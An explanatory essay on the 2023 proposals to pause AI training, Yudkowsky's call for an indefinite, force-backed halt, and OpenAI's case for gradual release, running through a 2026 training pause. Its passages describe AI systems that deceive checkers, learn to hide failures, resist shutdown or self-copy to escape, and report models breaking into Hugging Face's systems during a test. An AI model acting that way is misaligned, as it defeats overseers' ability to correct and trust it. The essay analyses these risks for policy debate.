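# OpenAI's case for gradual release and the 2023 proposals to pause AI

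## What the open letter and the TIME article asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking companies to pause work on artificial intelligence (AI) systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had been warning about smarter-than-human AI for two decades, replied in TIME that six months was far too short and that the halt should have no end date. OpenAI's leaders held that releasing steadily stronger systems was safer than stopping.

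GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI released it that same month, less than four months after its chatbot ChatGPT, and it did very well on standardised tests meant for people. Technology companies were already racing each other. In February Microsoft had launched a version of its search engine Bing that ran on OpenAI's technology, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

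In the training run that produces a model like GPT-4, thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit an enormous body of text. Researchers measure the size of a run by its compute, the amount of calculation that goes into it. Deployment, making the finished model available to users, is a separate step that can come much later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in May 2023 that the company had worked on GPT-4 for well over six months between the end of training and release, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). A call to "pause AI" could therefore mean stopping training, stopping releases, or both, and the institute and Yudkowsky both asked for a stop to training.

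### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, though most newspapers reported it a week later. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March; by 5 May the institute had 27,565. The letter asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange that quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

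Laboratories and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is a very high standard to meet in six months, given that the institute also wrote that nobody, not even their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control these systems. It also called for new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

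The institute's proposal would have allowed most AI work to continue. Laboratories could still do research below the threshold and make their existing systems more accurate and transparent, and companies could keep selling products already on the market.

In the letter's best-known passage, the institute quoted OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published a month earlier. It explained the company's thinking on artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. The quoted sentence said that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit how fast the compute behind new models grew. The institute replied, "We agree. That point is now."

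This was fair as rhetoric, since "at some point" committed OpenAI to nothing. But the institute wanted no growth beyond GPT-4 for six months, which was more than OpenAI had conceded when it wrote about limiting the rate of growth.

### The institute's case for it

Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", so the institute suggested a measure on 31 March in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It wrote that most researchers agreed the total computation in a training run was currently a good proxy for the power of the resulting model, so a pause could cover every run above some threshold. This is practical because a laboratory knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, but cannot know what the model will be able to do. However, OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so nobody outside the company could have set the threshold exactly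 at GPT-4's level. A fixed threshold would also permit more capable models every year, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

The FAQ's most persuasive argument is about competition. The institute believed that the leading laboratories would like a pause but felt pressure to keep training and releasing larger models. If all of them publicly committed to stop, none would fall behind the others. Only a handful of companies could train such models, which made an agreement easier to imagine.

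The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Biologists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) because of possible hazards, and the conference then prohibited some experiments and set rules for the rest. The field flourished afterwards. Asilomar shows that researchers can stop voluntarily and resume under rules, but it is weaker evidence that companies in a commercial race can do the same, because nobody was yet selling anything made with recombinant DNA in 1975.

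The institute said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. In the answer just before, it conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The two answers are in tension, because a pause long enough to get the protocols and regulators ready would also give rivals the time that the institute said they would not have. In the end, the institute claimed only that the six months could help channel political will.

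### How signatories read it

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to 143 early signatories of the open letter, heard back from 37 and spoke to 21. Almost none of them had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The signatories they interviewed shared a belief that development was going too fast and a wish to make developers, regulators or the public take notice. One thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The sample is small and self-selected, as the students say, but the interviews are a reason not to count every signature as support for the pause.

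Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the big AI companies, gave the clearest explanation of signing the letter without supporting all of it. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in May, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether he endorsed the moratorium. Marcus said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally". He said the focus should be a moratorium on deployment until developers had good safety cases, meaning evidence and argument that a system's benefits outweigh its harms. He was worried about companies releasing a system to 100 million people with no external review, and he was not sure that training the next model needed to stop.

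That policy differs from the one he signed. It works if the harm comes from people using a model, or from a model acting on people at scale, but it does much less if the model is dangerous before release. Yudkowsky's argument starts from that possibility.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In TIME he wrote that a six-month moratorium was better than none and that he respected those who had signed, but he thought they were understating the danger. The institute had written about "human-competitive" AI, while his concern was the superintelligence that would follow, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing. A rule about deployment would then come too late.

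The next premise is about alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or society intend. Yudkowsky accepted that people could in principle build a machine that cares about human beings, but he said nobody knew how, and he pointed out that modern systems consist of "giant inscrutable arrays" of numbers. He argued that a superintelligence without that care would not need to hate people to harm them, because it would have other uses for the atoms they are made of.

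Yudkowsky argued that people could not expect to win the resulting conflict. He compared it to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. He thought keeping the system inside a computer would not help for long, because laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences.

The proposed six-month pause was also much shorter than the time Yudkowsky thought safety work would need. AI research had taken more than 60 years to reach the capabilities of 2023, and he thought that making superintelligence safe "could very reasonably take at least half that long", or about 30 years. This was a guess by analogy, and he offered no research plan to support it, but six months would be too short even if the work took only five years.

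The most important premise in Yudkowsky's TIME article is that a method for making superintelligence safe has to work on the first critical try. When a bridge collapses, engineers can ordinarily find out why and build the next one to stand. But if the first real failure of a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from it. He added that hardly anything in science or engineering works on the first try.

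OpenAI also wanted to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, and in *Planning for AGI and beyond* it proposed to do so by deploying weaker systems and learning from them. The dispute is therefore about whether lessons from weak systems carry over to one strong enough to defeat its makers. Developers get many tries if the lessons carry over, but only one that counts if the strong system fails in ways that weaker ones never did. In his article, Yudkowsky asserts more than he argues that the lessons will not carry over.

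Yudkowsky was also unusually confident. He described everyone's death as "the obvious thing that would happen", while many researchers who take the danger seriously put the chance of extinction at around one in ten. Even a one-in-ten chance is ample reason to slow down, but the difference between the two estimates matters more in judging whether the large sacrifices he called for are justified.

### A halt enforced by airstrike

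Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the compute anyone could use to train a system and lower the cap over the years, because more efficient algorithms would allow more capable systems under a fixed limit. Lowering the cap is also relevant to whether capability would jump once a halt ended.

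In the TIME article, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

Critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and some said he had proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He answered in notes dated 30 and 31 March, now part of a reposted version of the TIME article. He wrote that he had described law and treaty, and that every law rests on force. People who defy a law go to jail, and an effective treaty may mean sanctions or war. He thought it more honest to say so than to hide it. He also denied proposing the first use of nuclear weapons. He wanted states to accept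 the risk that a nuclear power might retaliate after a conventional strike on its data centre.

This answers the charge that Yudkowsky wanted a nuclear attack, but not the more serious objection that a strike on a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war whoever fires first, as he had said himself. He also conceded that most treaties bind only the states that sign them and that striking a state that had not signed would be extraordinary. His precedent was Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. A strike is still worth the risk to someone nearly certain that the data centre will kill everyone, but if the chance is one in ten, the decision depends on how likely the war is, and Yudkowsky gave no number for that. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

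### The 2025 versions

Laboratories went on to train systems well beyond GPT-4, the original threshold. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the statement's early backers ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The statement drops the six-month term and any limit tied to a particular model. The institute has since listed 134,015 signatures for it, about five times as many as the 2023 letter had in May of that year.

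Signatories disagreed about whether the statement called for a ban. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had advised on the 2023 letter, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. In practice it is a ban until its conditions are met, and it does not specify who would judge whether the consensus is broad enough.

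The institute's demands have since become more specific. In September 2026 its president asked every country to require licences both before development and before release, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to halt work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

Yudkowsky restated his case with Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who, unlike him, had signed the 2023 letter. The thesis of their 2025 book is its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As The Decoder reported, they apply it to any superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". What is new is the detail on enforcement. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which turns the paragraph in TIME into fifteen articles:

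| Subject | Provision in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training runs above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | States report them in advance; an international agency may monitor or halt them |
| Chip clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) | Only in declared facilities, under the agency's monitoring |
| Suspected violations | Inspections, then trade restrictions, sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council |
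| Last resort | Sabotage or military action against AI hardware, including in states outside the treaty |

The drafters describe their numbers as best guesses, which the agency could revise. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly twenty times the upper limit, so the treaty would have banned the model that the 2023 letter used as its threshold. The treaty still allows airstrikes, but only after a sequence of milder measures, which states may skip in an emergency. A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it later tried to build a superintelligence.

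## OpenAI's answer: release gradually and set standards, not dates

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI were fictitious, but that the company would operate as if they were existential. It disagreed with the Future of Life Institute and Yudkowsky about how to handle those risks. OpenAI wanted to release each stronger system as it was developed and learn from the results, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, considers this the company's most important safety decision. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has worked this way since GPT-2 in 2019.

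### The case for learning by release

OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes it very hard to plan without trying things out. Its own experience supports this. In *The inside story of ChatGPT's astonishing potential*, a TED talk, Brockman (2023) recalled that OpenAI had been afraid people would use GPT-3, its 2020 model, mainly to spread misinformation and tip elections. The most common abuse turned out to be spam about Viagra. *Language model safety and misuse*, written after OpenAI had given outside developers access to its models for two years, reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones the company had feared most.

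Surprises like these do less damage when the model is weak. OpenAI wanted people to work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". It also kept its best models on its own computers and let customers use them over the internet. This let it watch for abuse and respond, the company explained in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). Release also improved the models. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, and that ChatGPT answers flagged as wrong by users were a main source of data for this improvement.

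But some of the lessons did not need a public release. When OpenAI first showed GPT-4 to Khan Academy, an education non-profit, the staff noticed that the model would accept a student's bad arithmetic. Brockman said that Khan Academy's founder gave 20 hours of feedback, and that within a couple of months OpenAI had taught the model to object. Gary Marcus made a similar point at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in May 2023. He said companies could release a system to a million people, or ten million, and find the risks before it reached 100 million. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) also described releasing models to gradually larger groups, but by then OpenAI's models were free to use in most of the world.

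OpenAI's next premise is that institutions adapt to what they have experienced. It wrote that a gradual transition gives people and policymakers time to see the benefits and downsides for themselves, adjust the economy and pass regulation. There is good evidence for this premise. ChatGPT did more to get legislators to hold a hearing on AI than years of papers about AI risk. Senator Josh Hawley said in his opening statement that the committee could not have held the hearing a year earlier, because the technology had not yet reached the public's attention.

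Altman put these premises together when Senator Chris Coons asked him how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to release. He first explained why the company releases models at all. He said that building a very powerful system in secret and then "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well, and that it was better for people to have contact with the systems while they were still "relatively weak and deeply imperfect". He added that this was the only way he had seen a technology of this magnitude reach a very good outcome, but he gave no examples.

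Many people who worry about AI share Altman's dislike of secrecy. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that secret development would make both loss of control and concentration of power more likely. But Altman compared gradual release only with secret development, the worst alternative, and a system can be unreleased without being secret. A laboratory could tell governments and outside scientists what it was training and let them test it, without selling it to anyone.

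He also said little about Coons's question. He said that a model has to meet a safety standard and that OpenAI had spent part of the time between GPT-4's training and its release "deciding also what the standards were going to be". So OpenAI chose the standards itself, after it had trained the model.

Brockman wanted much smaller steps between models. In a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison (2023) quoted in April, he suggested releasing successive checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of one training run), so that people would get a continuum of slightly better systems. He contrasted this with the "infrequent major model upgrades" of the past, which included GPT-4, then a month old.

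### Altman's replies to the letter

In his first reply, published in the Wall Street Journal on 29 March, Altman said the letter was "preaching to the choir" because OpenAI had been talking about these issues for longer and more loudly than anyone. He was objecting to being lectured and did not address the proposal. The institute had quoted OpenAI on the risks and was asking the company to act on what it had written.

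A week later OpenAI published *Our approach to AI safety*, which does not mention the letter. The company wrote that making a system safe before release might sometimes take longer than the six months it had spent on GPT-4. It also wanted effective governance at a global scale, "so no one cuts corners to get ahead".

Altman was more specific on 13 April, when he was asked about the letter at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). He also complained that the letter lacked most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed and left out the safety problems in what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4.

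Altman's complaint about nuance is fair to the letter, which does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". It is less fair to the Future of Life Institute, which had suggested a compute threshold two weeks before he spoke. Altman suggested something similar in May, when Senator Jon Ossoff asked him how a law could define the systems it covered. He said a compute threshold would be easiest, but he would have preferred to define the systems by what they can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Capabilities are a better target, but nobody can measure them until a model is at least partly trained.

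His other complaint was a good one. The institute asked laboratories to make existing systems safer, but it proposed no limit on what they could connect those systems to. OpenAI had just introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT use other services. Marcus told the senators that within weeks the plugins had led an outside developer to build Auto-GPT, software that gives a model access to the internet and to source code. "Auto-GPT frightens me," he said. A pause on training would have done nothing about it. But OpenAI had made the plugins, so Altman's point is also an argument for having released them more slowly.

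Altman gave his fullest answer at the hearing on 16 May, when Hawley asked whether he would pause development for six months or longer. He replied that "the frame of the letter is wrong", and that the important things were audits, red teaming (in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave) and safety standards that a model has to pass before training. He did not want a "calendar-clock pause". If everyone stopped for six months, he was not sure whether they would then stop for another six or come up with some rules.

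The Future of Life Institute wanted laboratories and outside experts to write the safety protocols during the pause, and it listed the regulation that governments should prepare in parallel. Altman was therefore wrong to describe the letter as a proposal to wait six months and then think about rules. But his question about month seven pointed to a real gap. The institute asked for a pause of "at least" six months without setting a condition for restarting. It did not say what would happen if the protocols were unfinished, although it had conceded that the wider governance work would take longer.

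Altman proposed standards for AI models, but no agency existed to enforce them. He told Senator John Kennedy that he would create one to license any effort above a certain level of capability, with the power to take the licence away. He would then write tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and have independent experts audit the results. As he described them, these tests would take place after training and before release. He never explained how a model could pass a standard before training, when it does not yet exist. Perhaps he meant a review of the plans or of the previous model. Until Congress created the agency, OpenAI would continue its work under standards it had written itself.

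Hawley then asked Christina Montgomery of IBM whether a pause would help people develop the protocols. She said she was not sure how practical a pause was. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that the rest of the world would not wait, and Cory Booker said that nobody would pause because no body existed to enforce it. Marcus, who had signed the letter, agreed with Booker. Booker's objection to the letter is stronger than any of Altman's, at least as a prediction, but it also applies to the licensing agency Altman proposed, which did not exist either.

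Two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy, so he could sign it without contradicting himself.

### Stopping training and defending release

Most of OpenAI's argument explains why it releases the systems it has, which does not address the institute's proposal to pause the training of new ones. Under the proposed pause, OpenAI could have gone on selling GPT-4, letting more people use it, collecting their complaints and improving it. The world would have had at least six more months to get used to GPT-4 before anything stronger arrived. OpenAI said it wanted this too, writing in *Our approach to AI safety* that "society must have time to update and adjust to increasingly capable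 AI", much as the institute wanted to "give society a chance to adapt".

If learning from weak systems is less risky than learning from strong ones, a laboratory has a reason to finish learning from one system before it trains the next. The argument for gradual release doesn't specify how long that should take, so six months could be too long or much too short.

OpenAI did have one argument that applies to training. It wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, because they follow instructions better and are easier to steer. On this view, halting progress in capability would also stall safety research. This is a serious objection to a halt of ten or thirty years, but a weak one to a six-month pause in 2023, when GPT-4 was a few weeks old and researchers had hardly begun to study it. Brockman also feared that holding back would lead to a sudden jump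 in capability later, but that depends on how fast chips and methods improve in the meantime.

Gradual release controls what the public can use, but a dangerous system could do harm before its release if it were stolen or if its makers used it themselves. Altman recognised this when Hawley pressed him. He said OpenAI saw nothing to make it fear that training its next model would itself create something dangerous, though he allowed that this could change. He was probably right, but his reassurance rested on a judgement about that model and did not depend on gradual release.

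### The argument against a permanent halt

Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite halt, so Altman's question about what happens after a pause does not apply. OpenAI's case against an indefinite halt is in *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, published on 22 May 2023. They do not mention the TIME article, but they explain why they would not stop for good.

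They expected superintelligence to lead to a much better world. They also thought it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop its creation, because the potential gains were enormous, the cost of building it was falling every year and the number of groups working on it was growing quickly. In their view, stopping every group would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might not work.

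The falling cost of building AI is the strongest part of this argument, because a ban that begins with a handful of companies has to cover more and smaller groups every year. Yudkowsky had seen this problem, which is why he wanted to track every GPU and keep lowering the cap on compute. He accepted the surveillance because he expected everyone to die without it, so the objection that it is intrusive does not answer him.

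OpenAI's plan needs inspectors too. The three men proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect any effort above some threshold, require audits, restrict deployment, and track compute and energy use. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. This would win support more easily than a ban because companies could keep working, and it would leave smaller models alone. But if the cost of building a superintelligence keeps falling, more people will be able to build one outside the authority's reach, and OpenAI did not explain how its plan would handle that better than a ban would.

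The plan also shows how OpenAI might have replied to the institute's "That point is now". OpenAI thought coordinated limits would probably be necessary for superintelligence. But it considered the risks of the systems of 2023 comparable to those of other internet technologies, and did not want to regulate those systems like superintelligence. So the two sides disagreed more about when to slow down than about whether to do so.

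### When lessons stop carrying over

Learning from release works as long as people can see a failure and correct it. A company can retrain or withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. It may be unable to do either with a system that can hide what it is doing or stop its makers from switching it off. In that case, Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try applies. The good behaviour of earlier systems would be weak evidence about such a system, because they were never able to resist.

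In his TED talk, Brockman described how people could miss a failure. If a parent checks only the floor of a child's room, he said, the child may learn to stuff the toys into the closet. The people who rate a model's answers can easily check a sum, but to judge a summary of a book they would have to read the whole book, which nobody wants to do. As the tasks get harder, feedback gets worse unless somebody finds a better way to give it. In response to Brockman's April statement, software executive Serge Toarca made the related objection that OpenAI tests its models only on their output, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman on AI Safety, Critics Remain Skeptical*.

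Brockman replied that people should go step by step, build a track record with the machines and have AI help them check AI. On stage he asked GPT-4 how much time had passed between two blog posts. It answered two months, then corrected this to two months and one week when he had it check its answer on the web. Such checks help catch mistakes, but they would be less useful against a system with a reason to deceive, since the checker might have the same reason.

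OpenAI later made its main assumption explicit in *How we think about safety and alignment*, writing that "in the continuous world" the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. If each system differs only a little from the one before, its failures should be familiar and its makers should be ready for them. Brockman thought technology generally develops this way, and told the TED audience that even nuclear weapons fit the pattern if you look at capability over time. Nuclear weapons are a bad example, because the Hiroshima bomb was more than a thousand times as powerful as the largest conventional bombs of the war.

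Even if progress is smooth, a system could improve in small steps and still pass the point at which it can resist correction. *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that once AGI could speed up its own development, the transition would probably go quickly in its final stages, even if it started slowly. Developers would then have the least time to learn from each system just when the systems were most dangerous. OpenAI's leaders seem to have known this, since they wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that, given the possibility of existential risk, "we can't just be reactive". Iterative deployment is a good way to find out how people will misuse a chatbot, but a system that can defeat its makers requires other safeguards as well. In 2023 OpenAI described the technical part of the problem as an open research question.

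### Releases and the race

The other objection is that each release makes rivals hurry. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, told Brockman on stage that OpenAI had started as a check on the big companies and was supposed to be able to slow the field down if necessary. Instead, he said, ChatGPT had sent Google and Meta scrambling to catch up, and they complained that they now had to release products without proper safeguards or go under. Marcus similarly told the senators that competition between search engines had forced Google's parent company, Alphabet, to rush out products and give safety less weight.

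Brockman answered that the default plan had been to build a very powerful system in secret, work out its safety at the end and then "push 'go'". He had always found that plan terrifying, and gradual release was the only alternative he could see. This defends gradual release against secrecy but does not address Anderson's charge, which was about what the other companies did next. OpenAI could learn a great deal about its own models from gradual release and still leave the world with less time, if three competitors skip their safety work to keep up.

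He had two better replies. One was that faster computers and better algorithms come from the whole industry, so somebody would have combined them before long. That is plausible, but ChatGPT would still have sped up the race somewhat. The other was that people were having the debate only because the technology had been released. The open letter came less than four months after ChatGPT. Release speeds up the companies and also alerts the people who might restrain them, but in early 2023 the companies were moving much faster than the governments.

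Before anyone raised the objection, OpenAI had conceded in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that "accelerating an unsafe race" was among the harms that could lead it to significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. It did not say how it would measure the race, or how bad the race would have to get for it to change those plans.

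## GPT-5 and OpenAI's conditions for stopping

In the spring of 2023, Altman said several times that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. If so, the company could have accepted the six-month pause and given up almost nothing. OpenAI did pause a major training run three years later, after its models had broken into another company's systems.

### Altman's denials

Altman told the Wall Street Journal on 29 March that OpenAI had not started training GPT-5. On 13 April, SiliconANGLE reported, he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, "We are not and won't for some time." He also said that an earlier version of the open letter had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. The published letter does not say this, but the rumour was already circulating. In February, analysts at Morgan Stanley had concluded from Nvidia's chip sales that training had begun, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5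 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). Chip sales are poor evidence for this because they don't show which model a customer is training.

At the Senate hearing on 16 May, Altman said that OpenAI was not training "what will be GPT-5" and had no plans to do so in the next six months. In June he told an audience in India that the company was "nowhere close" to starting. He said it was still looking for the new ideas it needed and had a lot of other work to do first, including safety audits.

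OpenAI began to talk differently about GPT-5 in the autumn of 2023. In October its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, described GPT-5 as a future model that might still make things up, as Meyer reported in *OpenAI’s winning streak falters with reported failure of ‘Arrakis’ project* (2023). In November Altman told the Financial Times that the company was working on GPT-5. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, which it did not name.

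The project, code-named Orion, went badly, according to Seetharaman's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (2024), published in The Wall Street Journal that December. OpenAI had been working on it for more than 18 months, according to PYMNTS's summary of the article, *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, so work had begun by June 2023, when Altman said "nowhere close". OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, each lasting months, and each time the model fell short of the researchers' hopes. Six months of training could cost about half a billion dollars.

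In February 2025 OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. Two former employees said the company had originally intended it to be GPT-5, but it never showed a big enough improvement over GPT-4 (Kahn, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, 2025). The GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 had a different design, which combined the quick answers of older models with the step-by-step working of newer "reasoning" models.

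None of this shows that Altman's denials were false. A company can spend months gathering data and testing designs before it starts the main training run, and the May 2024 announcement fits his forecast that OpenAI would not train GPT-5 before mid-November 2023. But the denials were narrower than they seemed. SiliconANGLE pointed out in April 2023 that Altman had not said he was pausing work on other models. OpenAI was developing at least one, Arrakis, which it hoped would make ChatGPT cheaper to run. It had abandoned Arrakis by the middle of that year. Altman's wording also did not rule out smaller runs to test ideas for GPT-5.

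"What will be GPT-5" is an especially weak phrase because OpenAI can choose a model's name at release. The company could have trained Orion throughout 2023 and Altman's sentence would still have been literally true, since Orion became GPT-4.5. There is no evidence that it did so. Altman would have told the senators more by saying how much compute OpenAI planned to use, and an outsider could in principle have checked that.

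### What a six-month halt would have stopped

A pause beginning on the date of the open letter would have ended on 22 September 2023. By Altman's account, that was almost two months before OpenAI might have begun training GPT-5. In the meantime, OpenAI could have collected data, tested designs on smaller models and kept improving GPT-4. GPT-4 already had versions that handled images and much longer texts, though The Decoder noted in April that only selected users had access to them.

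Google had more to lose from a pause. It was training Gemini, which was to be its most powerful system yet. When Google released Gemini in December 2023, it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests it had tried. If Google had paused, Gemini would probably have come later and OpenAI would have kept the best model for longer.

OpenAI might well have gained commercially from a pause that everyone observed, but Altman rejected one. This is some evidence that his objections were sincere, unless GPT-5 was further along than he said. He may also have doubted that his rivals would comply. The first six months of a pause would hardly have affected OpenAI, whose model set the threshold, which is awkward for the Future of Life Institute.

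### OpenAI's conditions on paper

Altman had rejected a pause of fixed length, but in 2023 OpenAI's own condition for changing course was vague. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI promised to change its plans if the balance of benefit and harm shifted, but this promise applied only to releases. OpenAI also called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, but did not propose one. It expected that developers would probably need to slow down together "at critical junctures". No outsider could have shown that the balance had shifted, so the decision to change course was entirely OpenAI's.

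OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is much more definite. It sets rules for handling models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rules cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and each area has two thresholds. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

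This is a good answer to the problem of what happens after a six-month pause ends, because the halt would start when a model became dangerous and last until the company knew what safeguards it needed. It would also stop development, which the 2023 condition did not.

The threshold for self-improvement may come too late, though. One of its two indicators is that a model lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Three months at that speed would equal fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate. The other indicator, an AI agent that does research better than human scientists, might give earlier warning.

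OpenAI also judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI disclosed the change publicly.

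In 2023, Altman had asked senators to create an agency that would license powerful models, but in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

OpenAI still thought that a wider slowdown might become necessary. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it wrote that safety research could help the world decide "whether the whole field should slow development" as systems capable of improving themselves came closer. The following June, in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed". They also made building an automated AI researcher one of the company's three main goals, and expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of its research by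 March 2028. They argued that people would need such systems to make enough progress on alignment. That may be right, but the same systems would also speed up capability research, and Altman and Pachocki did not explain how anyone would know that a slowdown was needed.

### The training halt of August 2026

OpenAI soon had to apply its rules. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. The company added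 that Astra played no part in the break-in.

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI linked both events to a broader slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, though smaller runs continued, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. By 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI was discussing resuming frontier training, so the hold probably lasted about two months.

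This was a real pause in training, though a partial one by a single company. It supports Altman's view that a halt should depend on evidence about particular models. But the break-in exposed a weakness in OpenAI's 2023 case for gradual release, because the models did the damage during an internal test. Yudkowsky had wanted to stop training because a model could be dangerous before anyone released it. Still, OpenAI was able to investigate the failure and tighten its security, as it had always hoped to do with systems that were not yet too powerful.

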